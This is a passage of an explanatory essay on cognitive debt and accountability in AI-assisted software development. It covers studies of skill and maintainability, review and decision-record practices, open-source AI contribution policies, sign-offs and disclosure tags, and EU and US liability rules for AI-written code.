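Other research has found smaller effects or none. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh with 21 people, in which comprehension hardly differed with and without AI, although participants who let the AI steer them struggled to explain their work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two major competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, those who shifted more towards AI use tended to do better where AI was unavailable. These are correlations, and strong programmers may use AI differently. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill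 Formation* (2026) notes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Whether other developers can change the code later

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers take longer to change code that others wrote with AI, as would be expected if AI-assisted code were generally harder to maintain. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and others without it. In the second, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without using AI.

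The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. This difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. Automatic code quality scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were nearly the same (8.49 and 8.44). The result is reassuring and comes from the best-designed experiment on the question. It rules out a very large handicap, but the sample was too small to detect a modest one. The first-phase developers also worked in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and those in the AI group had said they preferred working with AI.

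The result concerns technical debt more than cognitive debt. Nobody in the second phase had helped to write the code they received, so both groups started without its theory. Borg and colleagues compared two kinds of unfamiliar code, so their experiment can't show what a team loses when its members stop writing the program themselves. The result does count somewhat against Naur's strongest claim, since developers successfully extended a small application without talking to the people who wrote it. A program like Naur's 200,000-line monitoring system would be a much harder test.

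### Practices that may preserve understanding

Practitioners propose many remedies in the writing that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed. Most of the evidence for these remedies is indirect, so a team should start with the ones that take the least effort and save the others for code where a mistake would have serious consequences.

The simplest way to keep the team's understanding of the code is to have submitters explain each change in their own words before anyone merges it, including how it can fail and why they chose this approach. A short conversation works better than a text field, because a submitter can paste a model's explanation into the field. For the checkout, the reviewer could ask what the customer sees if the first request fails and the second succeeds. The mismatches Qiao and colleagues found suggest that such questions can reveal something the tests do not. A submitter who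 can answer them now may still not know the answers in six months.

Reviewers can test their understanding by predicting what the code will do before they run it. According to its description, the checkout waits up to ten seconds and retries twice. A reviewer might expect a customer to wait ten seconds if the bank never responds. But if the limit applies to each attempt, the customer waits 30 seconds for all three. The reviewer learns something about the code from the wrong prediction, even if 30 seconds turns out to be acceptable. Storey considers such surprises a reliable signal of cognitive debt, so a team could count them. None of the experiments above tested whether making predictions improves understanding.

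Decision records address intent debt. They state what the team decided, why, and what it rejected, and people should write them at the time because the reasons may be impossible to recover later. Suppose the reviewer has found a 14-second reply in the shop's logs and had the submitter raise the limit to 15 seconds. The record might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The checkout failed when the bank took more than two seconds to send its rates | Recorded: issue and server logs |
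| Decision | Wait 15 seconds per attempt and retry twice | Recorded: pull request |
| Reason for 15 seconds | The slowest known reply took 14 | Recorded: server logs |
| Rejected alternative | Yesterday's rates, because the shop must charge the current one | Recorded: review comment |
| Reason for two retries | Probably copied from the stock page, which also retries twice | **Reconstructed** by the reviewer |
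| Reason for the old two-second limit | Probably a default that nobody chose deliberately | **Reconstructed** by the reviewer |
| Undecided | Whether customers will wait 45 seconds if every attempt fails | Open question |
| Reconsider when | The shop changes banks | Recorded: review comment |

Without the labels, a guess will look like a requirement to colleagues and agents who read the file a year later. With them, anyone who wants to reduce the retries can see that there is no known reason not to. A model can draft such a record from the session, but the reasons it gives may be plausible without being the real ones, so a person should check the sources. Records also may not fully convey a design. In Naur's example, the second compiler group had plenty of documentation and still misunderstood the compiler's design.

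Several practitioners recommend rotating ownership, so that more than one person learns each important part of the system. Naur's argument supports rotating slowly. Newcomers acquire a theory by working closely with people who have it, so the old and new owners of the checkout should share the work for a while before the handover. Rotating people too quickly could leave nobody with deep knowledge of any part of the system.

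Writing some code by hand has the most experimental support, since people in three of the experiments learned or remembered more when they wrote code themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it, and those who made more effort on their own improved more. Writing all code by hand would lose most of the time that models save, so a team could limit handwritten code to the function that charges a card, or to a developer's first task in an unfamiliar part of the program.

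### When a model can explain the code on demand

One could argue that people no longer need to hold this knowledge, because a model can read the repository and explain any part of it within minutes. Naur would have disagreed, on the grounds that nobody can write down rules for judging which features are alike, just as nobody can for recognising a face. That argument doesn't settle the matter, because software now recognises faces without anyone having written such rules, and a model might also learn to judge what fits a program's design.

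Models already answer many everyday questions about code correctly. A model can find every page that uses the exchange rates and describe what each one does with them, and a developer can check the answer quickly. For a prototype or an internal report, the team may never need to know more.

Asking a model about the code doesn't help when the answer isn't in anything the model can read, for example if nobody recorded the reason for charging the current rate. Developers also may not think to ask. A developer who doesn't know that a lost reply can lead to a second charge has no reason to ask about lost replies, and may approve a change that makes them more common.

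Even a correct explanation helps only if the reader works with it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who questioned the chatbot about its code got the best quiz scores. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, however, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored no better than those who copied the requirements into the prompt (64% and 65%). Storey warns that generated documentation can make a team appear to understand its code and so make cognitive debt harder to notice. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool in which a model looks for outdated explanations and suggests topics for new ones, while people decide what matters and write the explanations themselves.

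Understanding the code is most valuable when there is little time to learn it. If the shop starts charging customers twice on a Saturday afternoon, a model may produce an explanation of the retry code and a proposed fix within a minute. Someone still has to judge whether the explanation is right, and whether to turn off the retries or close the checkout in the meantime. At least two people should be able to make that judgement about the code that charges cards without first having to learn how the checkout works. The team can safely rely on a model's explanations for the sales report.

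## Deciding who is responsible for the change

Suppose the shop merges the checkout change, and on a busy Saturday it charges customers twice. One developer prompted the agent and submitted the result, a colleague approved it, and a third person looks after the payment code. Asking which of them is responsible mixes up four things:

- Production: who or what wrote the code?
- Vouching: who assured the team that the change was fit to merge?
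- Repair: who has to fix it?
- Legal liability: who must compensate the people it harmed?

A human author normally took on the first two and often the third. A model can take on only the first, so the team has to assign the others deliberately.

| Candidate | Production | Vouching | Repair | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | No | Can write a fix, but has no duty to | No, since it is not a legal person |
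| Provider | Supplies the model | No, since it doesn't know the project | Of the model, not of the shop's code | Possible, but contracts usually limit it |
| Prompter | Shares in it by setting the task | Only after reading the result | If the team agrees | Usually falls on the employer |
| Submitter | Sometimes none | Yes | At least until the merge | Usually falls on the employer; a volunteer answers for a false sign-off |
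| Reviewer | No | Yes, for what they checked | If the team agrees | Usually falls on the employer |
| Maintainer | No | Yes, by merging | Usually, by default | Rare for volunteers |
| Employer | Through its staff | Through its approval rules | Has to pay for it | Usually first in line |

The submitter is the natural person to vouch for a change, because they chose to submit it. Responsibility for later repairs is harder to assign in open-source projects, where contributors may never return. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Pinto in which casual contributors were almost half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. In the paper's own survey, 41.8% of reviewers wanted evidence, before they started reviewing an AI-written change, that a known person would maintain it.

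### What open-source projects require

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Contributors are explicitly accountable for their changes under 43.4% of the policies, and the rest don't mention accountability.

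| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure | What the contributor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Permitted | Disputed among maintainers | Review all of it, check the licences, sign off and take full responsibility |
| LLVM (tools for building compilers) | Permitted if a person stays in control | Label substantial AI-written content | Read all of it before requesting review, and answer questions about it |
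| Requests (a Python library) | Permitted | Remove any tag that names a model as co-author | Take full ownership of every line |
| Zig (a programming language) | Banned, in code and in prose | Not applicable | Write the contribution themselves |

Newman and colleagues also list Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, among the organisations whose guidelines require a person to review every change. Hora and colleagues quote one of the more permissive policies, under which contributors to the browser extension Gemini Voyager "do not need to fully understand every line of code" from an agent.

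The Linux kernel's rules go back to a late 2025 meeting where, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now forbids assistants from sending anything themselves. An assistant that looks for bugs must also state what it could not build, test or reproduce, because maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports.

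### What a sign-off certifies

Kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each patch. The line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that many other projects also use. The contributor certifies one of three things:

- they created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this;
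- they received it from someone who certified the same, and have not changed it.

The contributor also agrees that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off.

The sign-off doesn't cover the code's quality, so a contributor could truthfully sign for code that is broken and that they have never understood. A separate kernel rule requires contributors to review AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

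A model can't sign the certificate, which is a legal statement about rights, because it can't hold or license rights and no court can hold it liable for a false statement. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so code that a model wrote almost alone may have no copyright owner. A model also sometimes reproduces code from its training data nearly word for word. The human signer can search for copied passages but can hardly rule them out.

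### Whether disclosure changes anything

A disclosure tag such as "Assisted-by" records that a model took part. In July 2026 kernel developers argued about whether to keep their tag in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). Jeff Layton objected that not everyone used it and that it gave AI companies free advertising. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep it because a patch made with a model's help has to be "evaluated differently than if it was made only by a person".

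Some maintainers had already stopped cooperating. One wrote in a related thread (2026) that they had set up an automatic rule to delete the tags from the networking code's history. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM" as a compromise. Hora and colleagues report that the kernel has since dropped the requirement to name models. By November 2026 the document on AI assistants no longer had a section on attribution. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still explain why reviewers benefit from knowing which parts came from a tool.

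Few contributors disclose AI use, even where projects ask them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the records of 19 scientific software projects. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure, and in the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 included it. Only three of the 11 quantum computing projects ask, and their median was 0.43%. Asking may help, but the two groups also differ in other ways. One person can also distort such figures, as in a project where a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure.

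*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Chen that found more disclosure and richer review discussion in projects that had adopted an explicit AI policy. The policies may not have caused the difference, since projects that write one may already have discussed changes more.

It is also uncertain whether a tag improves the reviewer's decision. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 28 students had to check and repair code from a model. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. But the much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of tags.

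Knowing only that a model took part doesn't help a reviewer much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposes a fuller record of what the model generated, what a person revised, which checks they ran, which assumptions remain open, and who will maintain the code. Nobody has tested this record, but it would at least give the reviewer a person to ask and something to check.

### What happens on breach

In the policies, Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 48.4% were closing pull requests with little or no review, 20.8% were bans on users, and 13.8% were bans on fully autonomous agents. The Ghostty terminal project puts offenders on a public list that other projects can use. LLVM's maintainers first ask the contributor to improve the change, and moderators can lock the discussion if that fails.

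Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because a project can seldom prove that someone used a model. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use. It also promises not to penalize contributors for using AI tools, which is sensible because a penalty would give them a reason to hide it. Reviewers can still wrongly suspect someone who wrote the code themselves.

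Individual reviewers are more lenient than these policies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners on how they handle a newcomer's pull request that looks like hasty AI output. Only 12.6% close changes that look unedited, while 55.6% first ask the contributor to show that they understand the change. Respondents may have wanted to appear welcoming, though, and a project that receives hundreds of such changes can't discuss each one.

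Respondents looked at the contributor's conduct in the current review. 82.4% gave high weight to a professional response to feedback, and only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. Many described review as an exchange in which they explain and teach more when the contributor has visibly made an effort. They considered stricter treatment fair if it responded to missing effort or evidence rather than to the use of AI itself. By that standard, a project that closes a pull request should state what is missing and how the contributor can reopen it, so that a newcomer who used a model but learned the code can still contribute.

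### What a reviewer adds to accountability

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, define accountability as the expectation of being held responsible for one's actions and having to explain them to others. They interviewed 16 software engineers, then held four focus groups of five or six participants who reviewed code together. In the second hour, each group considered review comments from ChatGPT.

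While writing code, the engineers felt individually accountable, citing their own standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. During the group review, they toned down their pride, accepted corrections and came to treat code quality as a shared responsibility. One interviewee said that if a bug got through, "my senior people will also be accountable", because they had approved the code as well.

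ChatGPT's review interrupted this shift. The engineers could use its comments, but they could not be accountable to it or share the blame with it. In *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami and colleagues, 2025), engineers dealing with a model reviewer again felt accountable mainly to their own professional standards.

The groups were small, the reviews were simulated, and the model was from early 2024. A better model would give better comments, but it still wouldn't have a reputation to lose in front of colleagues. The experiment also used the model as a reviewer, not as an author. If one model writes the code and another reviews it, the submitter is the only person who might feel accountable, and they may feel little pride in code they didn't write.

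Personal standards can still do much to make developers feel responsible for their code. *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers’ Perceived Code Accountability* reports interviews with 26 developers of open-source AI software, who felt accountable for their code even though their projects had no formal sanctions or rewards.

Shared responsibility requires a second person, and heavy users of agents often work without one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research up to mid-2026. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. For contributors the study classes as "fleet operators", the share fell below 30%. In repositories active throughout, it fell less, to a median of 40%.

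### Company rules that name an approver

A company can decide who must vouch for a change. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, after several outages, Amazon's retail business would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages.

Such a rule guarantees that there is a named person to ask about the change. It also sends more work to the people with the least time, who may not know the code despite their seniority. Some respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposed choosing the approver by subject instead, so that the owner of the login system approves changes to logins. For the checkout, the person who looks after the payment code is a better choice than a more senior engineer who has never worked on it.

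StrongDM, a company that builds software with agents, has the opposite rule. Newman and colleagues quote its instruction to agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Because no individual vouches for any particular change, the company has to vouch for the whole process.

### The law in December 2026

None of these rules determines who compensates an injured customer. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet interpreted it. It expressly treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if nobody was careless. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume the defect or the link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court can also order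 the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could presumably include the pull request, the reviewer's notes and the session record.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the shop's customers would need to use their contract with the shop and payment law to recover a second charge. The directive would apply if similar retry code in an insulin pump repeated a dose because a confirmation was lost. The pump's manufacturer would be liable whether an employee or a model wrote the code. The model's provider probably wouldn't count as the maker of a defective component, since the model isn't part of the pump.

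Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects, so it can't pass the claim on to a volunteer who signed off on the patch.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers legally responsible for fixing vulnerabilities in products such as smart locks and downloadable apps, though not medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and check the outside components they use, including open-source ones. These duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The act does not cover people who only contribute code to an open-source product they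 are not responsible for.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for faulty AI-written code, so general contract and injury law applies, mostly at state level. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it.

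### Approving what nobody understood

Suppose an engineer at the pump's manufacturer has an agent write the retry code and submits it without understanding how it works. The reviewer doesn't understand it either, but all the tests pass and the reviewer approves it. No test covers a lost confirmation. When a confirmation is lost, the pump repeats a dose, and a patient ends up in hospital.

Under the directive, the manufacturer has to compensate the patient. It could avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge had made the defect impossible to discover, but a single test with a lost confirmation would have revealed this one. The manufacturer also has to organise the repair, which will take longer because someone must first learn how the code works. The submitter and the reviewer both vouched for the change, but it is less clear how much assurance their approval gave.

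Arguably, it was worth nothing. Accountability, as Alami and colleagues define it, includes having to explain one's actions, and neither person can explain why the code seemed safe. They can only take the blame, which doesn't make the pump safer and can protect a manager who allowed 20 minutes for a review that needed a day. Reviewers who expect such blame may block everything, or approve quickly and hope nothing goes wrong.

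The best argument for holding people responsible for code they don't fully understand is that nobody fully understands the systems they approve. Engineers rely on compilers and libraries they have never read, and company directors sign accounts that other people prepared. A signature identifies the person to ask and gives that person a reason to insist on better checks. Liability also works even if nobody understands the product, because a manufacturer that must pay for defects has a reason to fund careful review.

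The reply is right about the manufacturer, but it only partly justifies the reviewer's signature. Someone who relies on a compiler relies on people who understand it, and a director can question the accountant. The reviewer of the pump's retry code had nobody to question. The signature falsely implied that a person had examined the code and found it safe.

A reviewer can avoid this by approving only what they have checked. The reviewer of the pump code could have written: "I read the dose limits and ran the tests. I could not follow the retry code and have not tested a lost confirmation." The gap would have been visible before the merge. The submitter could have simplified the code until both could explain it, or someone could have written the missing test. If a manager had read the note and ordered the merge anyway, the manager would have been the one vouching for the retry code.
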